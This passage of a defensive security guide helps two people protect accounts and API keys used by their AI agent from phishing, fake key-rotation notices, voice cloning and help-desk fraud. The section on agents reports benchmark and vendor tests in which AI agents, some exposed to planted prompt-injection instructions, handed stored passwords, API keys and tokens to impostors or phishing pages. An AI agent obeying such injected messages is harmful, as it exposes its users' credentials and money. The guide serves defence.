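Attackers also exploit passkey set-up. Microsoft describes callers who posed as IT staff, told employees that their passkey needed an urgent update, and sent them to a relayed login page. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* notes that the story was well timed, because Microsoft had begun in May to let administrators remind users to create passkeys. Ines and Jonas should start any passkey set-up themselves, from the site's settings page.

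An attacker who gets into an account can add a login method to keep access. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a phishing kit, iAuthFlow V2, that can register the attacker's own passkey on the victim's account. That passkey keeps working after the victim changes the password and ends all sessions. Anyone who suspects a break-in should therefore check the account's login methods and delete any they do not recognise.

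A passkey, like the code from Ines's phone, does not protect the session token that her browser holds after she logs in, as *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) notes. Shorter sessions and signing out after sensitive work limit how long a stolen token works. A stolen token may show up in the records as a session that suddenly continues from another address or type of browser.

Passkeys do not stop device-code phishing, because the victim logs in on the real site. Devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions, often display a short code that the owner enters on a website to connect them. The attacker starts this process on their own machine and persuades the victim to enter the code. The victim's passkey works normally, and the site then issues an access token to the attacker's machine. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That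 Bypasses MFA* (2026) reports that one such campaign affected more than 340 organisations in five countries.

A malicious app that asks permission to read email works in much the same way, because the victim logs in properly and then grants access. Ines and Jonas should enter a device code only if they started the connection themselves and have the device in front of them. They should also check each account's list of connected apps, because an unwanted grant will usually appear there even if the login looked normal. An organisation that never uses device codes can block them.

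A passkey's security also depends on the site and on where the passkey is stored. *Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026) describes sites that fail to check whether the user unlocked the passkey with a PIN or fingerprint. The passkey is only one factor on such a site, so someone who picked up Ines's security key might be able to log in with it. Many phones and password managers copy passkeys between devices through a cloud account. This makes losing a phone less of a problem, but the cloud account then needs strong protection too. NIST considers keys that cannot leave their hardware more secure and requires them at its highest level of assurance.

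None of these login methods stops someone from using a copied API key, so the key's own caps and permissions still have to limit the damage. Help Net Security notes that many organisations have gaps in their MFA coverage, particularly for the accounts that programs use.

### What model providers offer

OpenAI offers the strictest login setting described here, an option for ChatGPT accounts announced on 30 April in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). It also covers Codex, the company's coding agent, when people use the same login. The setting turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and account recovery by email or text message. Users need at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices. The setting also shortens sessions and sends an alert for each login.

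It therefore closes several gaps that an ordinary passkey leaves. According to OpenAI's instructions, a user with a passkey can still select "Try another method" when logging in to an OpenAI account without the setting. An attacker could use a relay page to push Jonas towards that option.

This protection also increases the risk of being locked out. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, users get recovery keys that each work once, and the account unlocks 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. The wait gives the owner time to notice a thief with a stolen recovery key, but it also delays an owner who has lost both passkeys. An owner who loses the recovery keys as well may lose the account for good, because support staff cannot reset it.

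The setting is not available for enterprise-managed accounts or accounts on a domain claimed by an organisation. Those organisations can require passkeys in their own central login system instead. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members of the programme that gives access to its most capable cybersecurity models to enable the setting. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that they need hardware passkeys from 1 September.

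Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* notes that OpenAI uses the same passkey standards as Google, Microsoft and GitHub. One security key can therefore hold separate passkeys for accounts with an AI provider, an email service and a code host. If a service offers "Sign in with Google" or emails a login link, the account to protect is the Google account or the mailbox. An old password may also still work on the service, which is worth checking.

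### Which accounts to secure first

Ines and Jonas should each have two security keys, one for daily use and one stored somewhere else, and register both with every account that accepts them. Doerfler and colleagues found that Google users with security keys passed only 67% of the login challenges in their sample, though almost everyone who attempted an answer succeeded. The usual trouble was probably that people did not have the key with them. After registering the keys, Ines and Jonas should remove the weaker login methods and keep any recovery codes on paper. A sensible order would be:

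1. **Email, and any cloud account that stores passkeys.** A thief with Jonas's mailbox could reset several other logins, and a thief with the cloud account might obtain the passkeys themselves.
2. **The brokerage.** It holds $50,000, and a full login may allow withdrawals even if the agent's token does not.
3. **The code-hosting site and the company that rents out the server.** Through either login, a thief might reach every token stored on the server.
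4. **The model provider and the gateway.** These can come last because less money is at stake while the spending cap is in place. The gateway's master key also needs replacing, since a passkey on the settings page would not stop anyone who already has it.

One of these accounts may not accept passkeys. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* found that business and finance sites were the largest category of sites offering passkeys, at 26.5%, but that does not mean most brokerages offer them. An app code or a prompt with number matching is the next best choice. A text-message code is still much better than a password alone, and if it is the only option, Jonas should ask his phone company to block transfers of his number without an extra check.

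## Recognising a fake key-rotation request

A passkey won't work on a fake site, but an attacker can still send a message that tricks Jonas into pasting an API key into an email or changing a setting in the agent's program. A security notice about rotating a key is a believable pretext for this.

### Why the request is believable

Providers sometimes ask customers to replace keys in a hurry. After the OpenCode breach in October, an affected user would have expected an urgent, technical message about API keys. They would have been right to act fast, because a thief's program can test a stolen key within minutes. Genuine rotation notices therefore share two common signs of phishing, urgency and jargon. A fake request also sounds protective, so people who obey it may think they are being careful.

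In September 2026, customers of CoinTracking, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, received almost exactly this request. The attacker had broken into Brevo, a company that sends marketing emails for other businesses. According to Arntz (2026), in *Crypto customers targeted by scammers after email marketing provider breach*, the emails posed as data breach notices, asked customers to "refresh API Keys" and contained a malicious link. They came from legitimate company domains, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them. Brevo found that the attacker had entered 138 customer accounts, exported the contacts from 43 and sent phishing emails from six. Nobody yet knew how many recipients had fallen for them.

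A similar campaign a year earlier targeted programmers who publish packages on crates.io, the public registry for the Rust language. The attackers claimed someone had breached the registry and urged recipients to "rotate your login info" on a fake GitHub login page. Help Net Security's *Phishing campaign targets Rust developers* (2025) notes that the emails arrived minutes after the recipients had published something, when a message from the registry would have seemed natural. They also got past Gmail's spam filter. The Rust Project's *crates.io phishing campaign* (2025) reported the same day that there was no evidence of a breach. The attackers asked recipients to rotate a login rather than an API key, but the pretext was the same.

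### What the attacker may ask for

Fake rotation requests differ in what the attacker hopes to get:

| Request to the operator | What the attacker gains | How a genuine change works |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the console through a link | Password, code and session | The operator opens the console independently |
| Send the old key "for checking" | A working key | The provider revokes the key without seeing a copy |
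| Install a new key or service address | The agent's prompts and answers, perhaps the real key | The operator creates the key in the console |
| Reset the second factor | A login method or token on the account | The operator starts the reset from the account settings |

The request for the old key is the easiest to recognise, because the provider already has a record of every key it issued. OpenAI states that it does not ask for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. In the Brevo incident, customers of Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, received a closely similar request. They were sent a false report of a hardware flaw and a link to an app that asked for their wallet backup, which lets anyone who has it take the coins.

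A new service address is harder to notice. The agent's program has a setting for the address where it sends model requests. If Jonas changed it to the attacker's server, each request would give the attacker the agent's instructions, its documents and the real model key. The server could forward the request to the provider and return the answer, so the agent would appear to work normally. It could also alter the answer, as an intruder in a gateway could. A "replacement" key from the attacker's own account at the real provider is even harder to notice because the address does not change. The attacker may be able to read that account's logs. With the replacement key in use, the usage page for Jonas's account would show no calls while the agent was still busy. The campaigns described in this section used neither trick.

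Requests to reset the second factor can work even against people who are moving to passkeys. According to The Hacker News (2026), victims of some fake IT calls about passkeys thought they were adding a passkey on Microsoft's site while the attacker registered his own on their accounts.

### The npm emails of September 2025

The best-documented case is also a request to reset a second factor. npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, where maintainers publish new versions through their accounts. On 8 September 2025, some maintainers received an email that appeared to come from npm. According to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025), the attackers claimed that the recipient had not updated their two-factor settings for over 12 months, and threatened to lock outdated accounts from 10 September. No API key was involved, so this is an analogue of a rotation request,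 but the attackers' reason, that the credential was too old, is also a familiar reason for scheduled rotation.

One recipient was Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most widely used packages on npm. He followed the link, and the fake site captured his password and code (Krebs on Security, 2025). The attackers then published tampered versions of 18 packages, which together are downloaded about 2.6 billion times a week. *We Got Lucky* (Eriksen, 2025) cites an estimate that the tampered versions were downloaded about 2.6 million times. Junon had no control of his account for nearly 12 hours. The password reset did not work, and he could reach npm only through a public help form.

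A maintainer of DuckDB, a database program, fell for the same email. According to the team's post-mortem, reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59037* (2025), the fake site forwarded everything to the real one, so he saw his actual profile and settings, and the reset he carried out took effect at npm. Meanwhile, the attackers added an API token to the account and used it to publish tampered versions of four packages. The team noticed within four hours. They later thought the maintainer should have been suspicious when his browser did not fill in the saved password, as it would have on the real site.

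Socket's *DuckDB npm account compromised in continuing supply chain attack* found only about $600 in the wallets linked to the campaign at the time. The tampered code was designed only to divert cryptocurrency payments, but it ran on company machines and build servers, where it could have collected cloud keys instead.

Junon, posting as junon, wrote that he had taught colleagues not to click links in security alerts, but had been stressed and in a rush. The odd web address, npmjs.help, did not seem impossible to him because npm's real support staff wrote to him from githubsupport.com. He also acknowledged that a more modern second factor would have protected him.

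### The Claude appeal emails of April 2026

From 20 to 22 April 2026, attackers posing as Anthropic emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations. Microsoft found that 62% of the targets were in the United States and 56% worked in information technology. The attackers told recipients that their Claude account had broken the usage policy, that Anthropic had opened an appeal, and that some features would be limited until the appeal ended.

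The attached PDF looked like an official form, with an appeal number and a link. The link led to a page that checked whether the visitor was human, probably to block automated security scanners. A second page displayed a one-time access code to copy, apparently only to make the process feel official. The last page was gone by the time Microsoft investigated, but other evidence suggested that it was a relayed Microsoft login.

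This case is also an analogue, since the emails didn't ask recipients to replace a key. The attackers exploited the fear of losing a service, and were probably using Claude only as bait to get into Microsoft accounts. Anyone who normally logs in to Claude another way should be suspicious if a Claude appeal leads to a Microsoft login page.

Other attackers have sent fake bills. *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an email about a false $23.80 charge, with a Google link that led to a copy of OpenAI's login page. *Phishing Campaigns Targeting AI Solutions Providers* (Mertens, 2026) reports a payment request that arrived at the end of the month, when many subscriptions renew. An attacker could similarly time a fake key-rotation request to follow a publicised breach.

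### How the Mixpanel breach could make a false notice credible

Attackers can also make a notice more convincing with accurate details about the recipient. In November 2025 someone stole data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse visits to its developer website. The intruder got in with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

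OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The data did not include passwords or API keys. OpenAI warned that the details could help with phishing but did not report any such attack.

Suppose Jonas had been in that data. A false notice could address him by name, quote his organisation ID and mention a login from his city in his usual browser. The organisation ID would probably be the most persuasive detail, because few people outside the company would know it. But these details would show only that the sender had seen some data about Jonas, not that the sender worked for OpenAI or that anything was wrong with his key.

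The timing would also have helped an attacker. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and OpenAI announced it on 26 November, so the thief had more than two weeks when customers had no reason to be suspicious. After that, a fake notice could have cited a real incident. In its own notice, however, OpenAI said it was not recommending password resets or key rotation, so anyone who read that notice on OpenAI's website would have seen that it contradicted a rotation request citing Mixpanel.

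### Whether training helps

Many organisations send employees simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital group randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Over eight months in 2023 it sent ten different simulated emails, roughly one a month to each person. Those who clicked saw a lesson, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group.

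Trained employees were 9.5% less likely to click on a fake email than the control group, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. Which email they received mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake request about an Outlook password and 31% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy. A separate annual security course made no detectable difference, no matter how recently someone had taken it.

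A 1.7-point improvement does not protect anyone for long. Someone with a 10% chance of clicking on each message has a 65% chance of clicking at least once in ten messages. If the chance per message falls to 8.3%, the chance over ten messages is still 58%.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway. The experiment counted clicks, not stolen passwords, and someone whose account accepts only passkeys may click without losing the account. The low numbers for password emails may not apply to programmers, for whom a notice about a key may be as routine as one about vacation policy is for a nurse.

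Other studies disagree about the size of the benefit. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that regular simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% over six to eight months. The study measured a fall over time, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods did not fully rule out other explanations. Ho and colleagues warn that such a fall can also occur when later emails are less convincing, so studies need to compare trained people with an untrained group that gets the same emails. An earlier controlled trial of 14,000 employees over 15 months found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm.

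*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. Simulated phishing helped in that study because it periodically reminded people of the threat, while few of them read the lessons. Lain concludes that phishing exploits lapses of attention more than lack of knowledge, which fits Junon's account of his mistake. An experiment with 355 university members, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), is consistent with this, since mindfulness training worked better than teaching more rules. Ines and Jonas could send each other an occasional reminder, but they should not expect it to work on a hectic morning.

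### When the agent receives the request

Ines's agent can read her mail, so it may see a rotation request before she does. It might open the link or send a key. It might also list the request as an urgent task in the morning summary without the sender's address, so a fake notice would reach her from a source she trusts.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, a benchmark from November, tested how easily agents fall for this sort of deception. They built 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with simulated applications for payments, work, travel and other purposes. A language model, GPT-5.4, played an impostor who could reach the agent only through messages. The attack succeeded if the agent transferred money or gave away sensitive information. In a second version, the impostor also included planted instructions of the kind used in prompt injection. These are some of the success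 rates:

| Model running the agent | Chinese | English | English, with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 88.8% |

Planted instructions made some models more vulnerable and others more cautious, perhaps because they detected an obvious injection. The safety prompt almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese but did little against planted instructions in English. It also raised the share of legitimate requests that the agent refused from 45% to 55%.

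The agents rarely checked what they were told. In the Chinese tasks, they verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and no model reached a third. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to contact anyone for confirmation. The failure most relevant to a fake rotation notice occurred in some runs, when the agent opened a phishing page, fetched the user's real login from the password manager and submitted it.

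The benchmark does not show how often an agent would fall for such a notice. Many of its tasks involved requests for money, such as for a parent's supposed medical emergency. The simulated applications also lacked MFA, which might have blocked some attacks. A different impostor might have done better or worse.

An agent may need little pressure to give up credentials, as tests by the login company Okta show. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on an imaginary pie shop's website. The agent, which ran on a model without the usual safety training, put its stored passwords, an API key and a GitHub token in the email address box. In another test, an agent handed over a token for a Gmail account and only then warned that the user should revoke it, which was too late to help. These tests were demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

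Limiting what the agent can do is therefore safer than relying on its judgement. If a credential broker holds the keys, the agent has only a placeholder to give away. The agent should not be able to create keys, change login methods or edit the service address. It should pass any message it finds about credentials to Ines, marked as unverified, with the sender's full address and no working links.

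### What to do with a rotation request

Ines and Jonas need a procedure they can follow when they are tired, because Junon knew the right rule and still clicked. They should save the address of each provider's console now, before any notice arrives. They can also afford to ignore the deadline in the message. If they are worried about a key, they can rotate it themselves from the real console, which gives an impostor nothing even if the notice was fake. When a request arrives, they should:

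1. Leave its links, attachments, phone numbers and reply address alone. This applies even if the sender's address is correct, as it was in the Brevo case.
2. Open the console from the saved address. If the password manager does not fill in the password or the browser offers no passkey, they should stop and check the address.
3. Look for the notice in the console and on the provider's official website. Its absence does not prove that the message is fake, because a provider may write only to affected customers. If they find nothing, they can ask the provider's support staff through the console.
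4. Check the account for unfamiliar keys, tokens and login methods. If someone has already clicked and logged in, this may reveal an addition like the token on DuckDB's account.
5. Send the other person a screenshot, so that nobody clicks the link by accident, and have them confirm the request through a separate channel before anyone installs a key or changes an address that came with it.

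## Confirming a request through a second channel

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel independent of the one it arrived on. If a colleague appears to email Jonas asking him to install a new key, he might call the colleague on a number he saved last year. An impostor who wrote the email usually can't answer that call. The check works even if Jonas doesn't notice that the email is fake, which is useful because people can know the warning signs and still be fooled, as Junon, the npm maintainer, was when he clicked a phishing link.

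NIST's login standard, by Temoshok and colleagues, uses a similar term, "out-of-band authenticator", for a device, usually a phone, that helps a person prove their identity to a website. The site might text Jonas a code, for example, which he types into the login page. The code helps the site check Jonas's identity, but it does not help Jonas check whether the request that made him log in is genuine. A thief who calls Jonas may even ask him to read out the code as a "confirmation". The FBI advises people never to give such a code to anyone by email, text or messaging app.

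### Testing whether two channels are independent

A second channel can confirm a request only if someone who controls the first channel couldn't also control the second. A reply to a suspicious email fails because it goes back to the sender. A call to the number in the email's signature fails too, since the impostor chose that number. A chat message may also fail if Jonas uses email and chat on the same laptop, because an infostealer on it could steal both sessions.

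Ines's agent can send mail in her name, so anyone who copied its email token could write to Jonas from her real address. NIST does not allow email as the second channel for a login, partly because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox. JD Supra's *Sophisticated social engineering schemes targeting business bank accounts* describes a fraud in which the bank received an email authorising one of the transfers. The business's manager insists she did not send it. U.S. Bank nevertheless suggests a company email as one way to confirm an urgent request, which would be unsafe if the attacker were already in the company's mail system.

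In Fortune (2026), a reporter describes nearly falling for an attack that came through a known source's Telegram account. Hackers had hijacked the account in early March and were targeting the source's contacts. The reporter confirmed this by calling the source's mobile phone, but only after wiping the laptop. A Telegram message would have gone to the hackers, who could have answered it. The source had asked Telegram for help several times over three weeks without a response, which shows that an attacker can keep control of a familiar account for some time.

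Phone calls can also be spoofed. The FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US deposit insurer, warns in *Call Spoofing Scams* that fraudsters can make a bank's name and number appear on the victim's phone. One bank reported $5 million in recent attempts. Jonas should therefore hang up and dial the number himself.

Even an outgoing call to confirm a request can reach the wrong person. Prince (2007), in *Phishers Use Call Forwarding to Mask Fraud*, reported an attack that tried to trick bank customers into forwarding their calls to the attacker, who could then answer the bank's fraud check. Banker & Tradesman describes banks that sent fraudulent wire transfers even after calling the business and receiving confirmation. A thief who took over Jonas's phone number could likewise answer when Ines called him to confirm a request.

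Two checks give much better protection when they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake request gets past a phone call 5% of the time and past a check of the provider's console 5% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both checks fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single cause defeats both, such as malware on the phone that Jonas uses for calls and for the console. The combined failure rate is then 2% plus 0.25% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.2%, which is about nine times as high.

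Adding a third check that also fails 5% of the time, and that the same malware would defeat, lowers the chance that all the checks fail only to about 2.0%. Keeping two checks but halving their shared risk to 1%, perhaps by checking the console on another device, lowers it to about 1.2%. Ines and Jonas would therefore gain more from making their two checks more independent than from adding a third.

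### Choosing the second channel

Calling **a number already on file** is a good way to confirm a request from a colleague, or from a company that answers its phone. If there is no number on file, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) recommends looking one up independently and ignoring any contact details in the message. If a known contact writes from a new number or app, the FBI (2025) advises checking the new details through a channel the person has already confirmed.

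Jonas should ask an open question, such as "What did you want me to change?", because a colleague who sent some other email that morning might truthfully answer yes to "Did you email me?" He should also keep important phone numbers on paper, since a thief with access to Ines's email account might be able to edit the contacts stored there.

The provider's console is a good place to check notices about keys, bills and account settings, and it is the main option when a provider has no phone line for small customers. Jonas can contact support staff through the console. He should not search the web for a support number, because a scammer may have published the one he finds. He can check a new service address against the provider's official documentation.

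Support staff may take days to answer. Until they do, Jonas should not install anything that came with the message. If nobody confirms the request, he should leave the setting unchanged. Ines should repeat the check on her own laptop if his might be infected.

**An agreed phrase** is useful when the usual number is unavailable, for example because Jonas has lost his phone and is calling from a borrowed one. The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. The person making the request should say it first, because otherwise an impostor could call Ines and get her to reveal it. Jonas and Ines should replace the phrase after each use, since anyone who overhears it can reuse it, and keep it out of email, chat and any documents the agent can search.

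**Approval by a second person on separate hardware** suits changes that could cost a lot of money. U.S. Bank recommends that no single employee be able to request, approve and carry out a transfer. Ines should look at the setting itself, using her own laptop and login. Jonas's screenshot of a suspicious message helps her judge the message but doesn't show what the proposed change would do.

**A waiting period** suits changes that are not urgent and would be hard to undo, such as adding an account for withdrawals. It gives the owner time to notice a change they did not request. In the fraud that JD Supra describes, someone started 28 transfers worth about $2.2 million within minutes, too fast for anyone at the business to review them. The bank stopped 16 and flagged the rest, which are believed to be frozen.

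A delay helps only if the owner sees the alert. Attackers sometimes flood a victim's inbox as a distraction, so alerts should go to both people, and preferably to their phones too. Revoking a leaked key should never require a delay.

### Cloned voices and false video calls

Call-backs would be less safe if they depended on recognising the other person's voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners said yes to 59% of pairs that combined a real recording with an AI clone of the same speaker, and to only 69% of pairs in which both recordings were real and came from the same speaker. Someone who relied on such judgements would accept most clones and reject the real person almost a third of the time.

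*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on voice identification, describes an experiment in which listeners heard AI voice clones of more than 200 speakers. They accepted a clone as the real speaker in about 80% of trials, and correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Ines might do better than the listeners in Tang and Groh's trials because she knows Jonas's voice well. Earlier research has found that people match familiar voices more accurately, and in about 78% of the trials the listener did not recognise the speaker. But the listeners had been asked to compare voices, while Ines would be thinking about the request. She could also put anything odd down to a bad line or a supposed cold.

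A listener's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a voice is real. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people sorted 16 short scam-call recordings into human and AI voices. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. Many relied on pauses and filler words such as "um", which the researchers had put into both kinds of recording. The study was small and used generic AI voices, so it does not show how well people detect a clone of someone they know. The FBI still suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice, though it acknowledges that a clone can sound nearly identical to a known contact.

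Criminals have used cloned voices for large thefts. The security company Phishing Tackle, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF, describes an entrepreneur who sent several million francs to an account in Asia in early 2026 after speaking for about two weeks with someone who sounded like a trusted business partner. Repeated calls would probably make the voice seem more trustworthy, even though they all came from the same impostor.

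In an earlier case, from early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the company. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes a senior police officer, Baron Chan, as saying that the scammers had used public video and audio to impersonate every other participant. The employee may have felt that several colleagues were confirming the request, but they were all on one channel, which the scammers controlled.

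Neither account describes a victim calling a number on file and reaching a cloned voice. Cloning a voice does not by itself redirect such a call, but a thief who had also taken over Jonas's number could answer Ines's call in his voice. For the most serious changes, Ines and Jonas should add the agreed phrase or confirm in person.

### Password resets at Clorox

An attacker may not need to deceive the account's owner if a help desk will reset the login. In July 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's allegation that a caller posing as an employee claimed to have no password for the company's Okta login or its private network. Clorox alleges that the help-desk worker reset both without checking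 the caller's identity.

The caller then said that MFA was not working, and the worker reset that as well. In further calls the same day, the attacker got more resets and had the phone number for text-message codes changed. After using the account to study the company, the attacker repeated the trick with an IT security employee's account, which had wider access.

Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one of the lawsuit's transcripts. When the caller said, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the worker offered to provide one.

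Clorox says its rules required workers to direct callers to a tool that verified their identity. If the tool was unavailable, workers were supposed to ask for the account's username and the name of the caller's manager. That check would have been weak because an outsider might find out both. Calling the employee's existing number before the first reset would have been stronger. But once the attacker had changed the phone number, a call-back might have reached the attacker. A request to change a phone number therefore needs confirmation through the old number.

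The rules also required an email to the employee and the manager after each reset, and Clorox says the worker sent none. Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It wants $380 million in damages. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Clorox's account is correct.

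Ines and Jonas have no help desk, but their phone company and email provider do. They should find out what a caller must provide to reset each login, and add a PIN or a call-back where the company offers one.

### Three approvers and one false screen at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 even though it required several people to approve large transfers. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off on what looked like a routine transfer. They approved it through the website of Safe, a company whose free software lets a group control an account jointly.

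Hackers who the FBI says were working for North Korea took over the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit's executives used to approve transfers. Weiss (2025), in *How North Korea cracked Bybit's crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion*, reports that the hackers added code to the website that targeted only Bybit. The website showed the executives the transfer they expected, but their signatures approved a different instruction, which gave the hackers control of the account. The hackers removed the code two minutes after the theft.

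The executives also had hardware devices for signing, separate from the website. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. But that check would have been difficult. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that some devices cannot display the contents of such a request, while others show hard-to-read technical data. The false instruction imitated an ordinary transfer, and Bybit had signed a similar-looking one in January.

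If each executive had a 5% chance of missing the fraud when shown the true instruction, three people checking independently would all miss it about once in 8,000 cases. That figure doesn't apply if the website shows all three the same false details, because even a careful reader would find nothing wrong. A fourth approver using the same website would have added almost no protection.

Bybit needed a check that did not rely on Safe's website. Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules, which they think might have prevented the theft. One rule might allow only plain transfers to Bybit's own accounts. The service would have to run before the last person signed, because anyone who had all the signatures could submit the transaction. Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but changes to Safe's website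 were probably outside its scope.

Ines and Jonas could have the same problem with their rule that orders above $2,000 need approval. If the approval page runs on the agent's server, an intruder there could display an order for twenty shares and send a different one. Asking both of them to approve the order would not help. They would be safer running the approval page on another machine that sends exactly the order it displayed.

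### A written protocol for Ines and Jonas

Ines and Jonas could keep a one-page protocol on paper, together with the phone numbers and console addresses they need. The amount of checking depends mainly on whether a change could give someone more access or more money:

| Change | Confirmation needed |
|---|---|
| Revoking a key, pausing the agent or lowering a limit | None, but tell the other person afterwards |
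| Replacing a key with one they created in the console, with the same permissions | None, but tell the other person afterwards |
| Installing a key, program or service address that came in a message | Confirmation from the provider or sender, then the other person's approval |
| Raising a spending cap or order limit, or widening a key's permissions | The other person's approval |
| Changing a login method, recovery address or phone number, or adding a withdrawal account | The other person's approval with the agreed phrase, then a 24-hour wait |

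For any change that needs confirmation, they would follow these steps:

1. Write down exactly what the request would change, and stop using the channel it came by.
2. If it came from outside, contact the supposed sender through a number or address on the paper list. If it seems to come from Ines or Jonas, call that person.
3. Have the other person open the setting on their own laptop and compare the proposed change with the written description. They then approve it in a call to a number on the list, or in person.
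4. Make the change, and have the other person check the result from their own login.
5. Record the date, the change and how they confirmed it.

Urgency is the most likely reason people will skip these steps. The first two rows of the table should remove much of that pressure, because they let either person revoke a key or stop the agent in an emergency without waiting for anyone. Both people therefore need logins that allow this. A false alarm would lose them a few hours of the agent's work.

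A change that gives more access has to wait for confirmation, even if Jonas is on a plane and the agent has reached its spending cap. Neither of them should be able to waive the rule by message, since an impostor would ask for exactly that. They should agree in advance that hanging up and calling back is normal, so nobody feels rude doing it. If the protocol proves too slow, they can shorten it together when nothing is urgent.

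Once a month, they should compare their record with each provider's log of settings changes, if the provider keeps one. A change that appears only in the provider's log means that one of them skipped the protocol or that someone else has access to the account.

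## Revoking and replacing a key that may have leaked

If Ines and Jonas find a change in a provider's log that neither of them made, they should assume that someone else has had one of their credentials. A supplier's breach notice, once they have confirmed it, calls for the same response, as does a key that one of them pasted into public code. Creating a new key is not enough, because the old one keeps working until the service that issued it stops accepting it. They should take these steps in order:

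1. List everything the key could reach, including other credentials.
2. Decide whether to revoke it at once or after a replacement works.
3. Revoke it.
4. Try the old key and confirm that the service refuses it.
5. End the sessions, and revoke the keys and tokens, that someone could have obtained with it.
6. Read the logs from the day of the leak onwards.
7. Record who finished each step and when.

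The first two steps should take minutes. If Ines and Jonas are unsure what the key could reach, they should revoke it and finish the list afterwards.

### Why deleting a published key does not disable it

Deleting the file is often the first thing someone wants to do after finding a key in public code, but it does not disable the key. The service that issued the key checks it against its own records, which do not change when the file is deleted. Any copies that other people have already made also remain.

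Deleting the file may not even remove it. Code-hosting sites keep earlier versions of a project, and an old version can remain available to anyone who has its identifier, even after the owner rewrites the project's history. LiteLLM, the company behind the gateway of that name, published a master key by mistake in May 2026 and rewrote the history to remove it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's account of what followed, still linked to the May version of the file in October. Ines and Jonas should therefore revoke a published key before cleaning up the code.

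### Listing what a thief could have reached

The inventory lists each credential's permissions, but a thief may be able to use one credential to get others. A thief with the present code-hosting token, for example, could add a few lines to the agent's program to copy every key on the server. If that token leaks, Ines and Jonas have to replace the brokerage and email tokens as well. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) similarly advises people who may have run a tampered version of its security scanner to treat every secret that the affected automated jobs could read as exposed.

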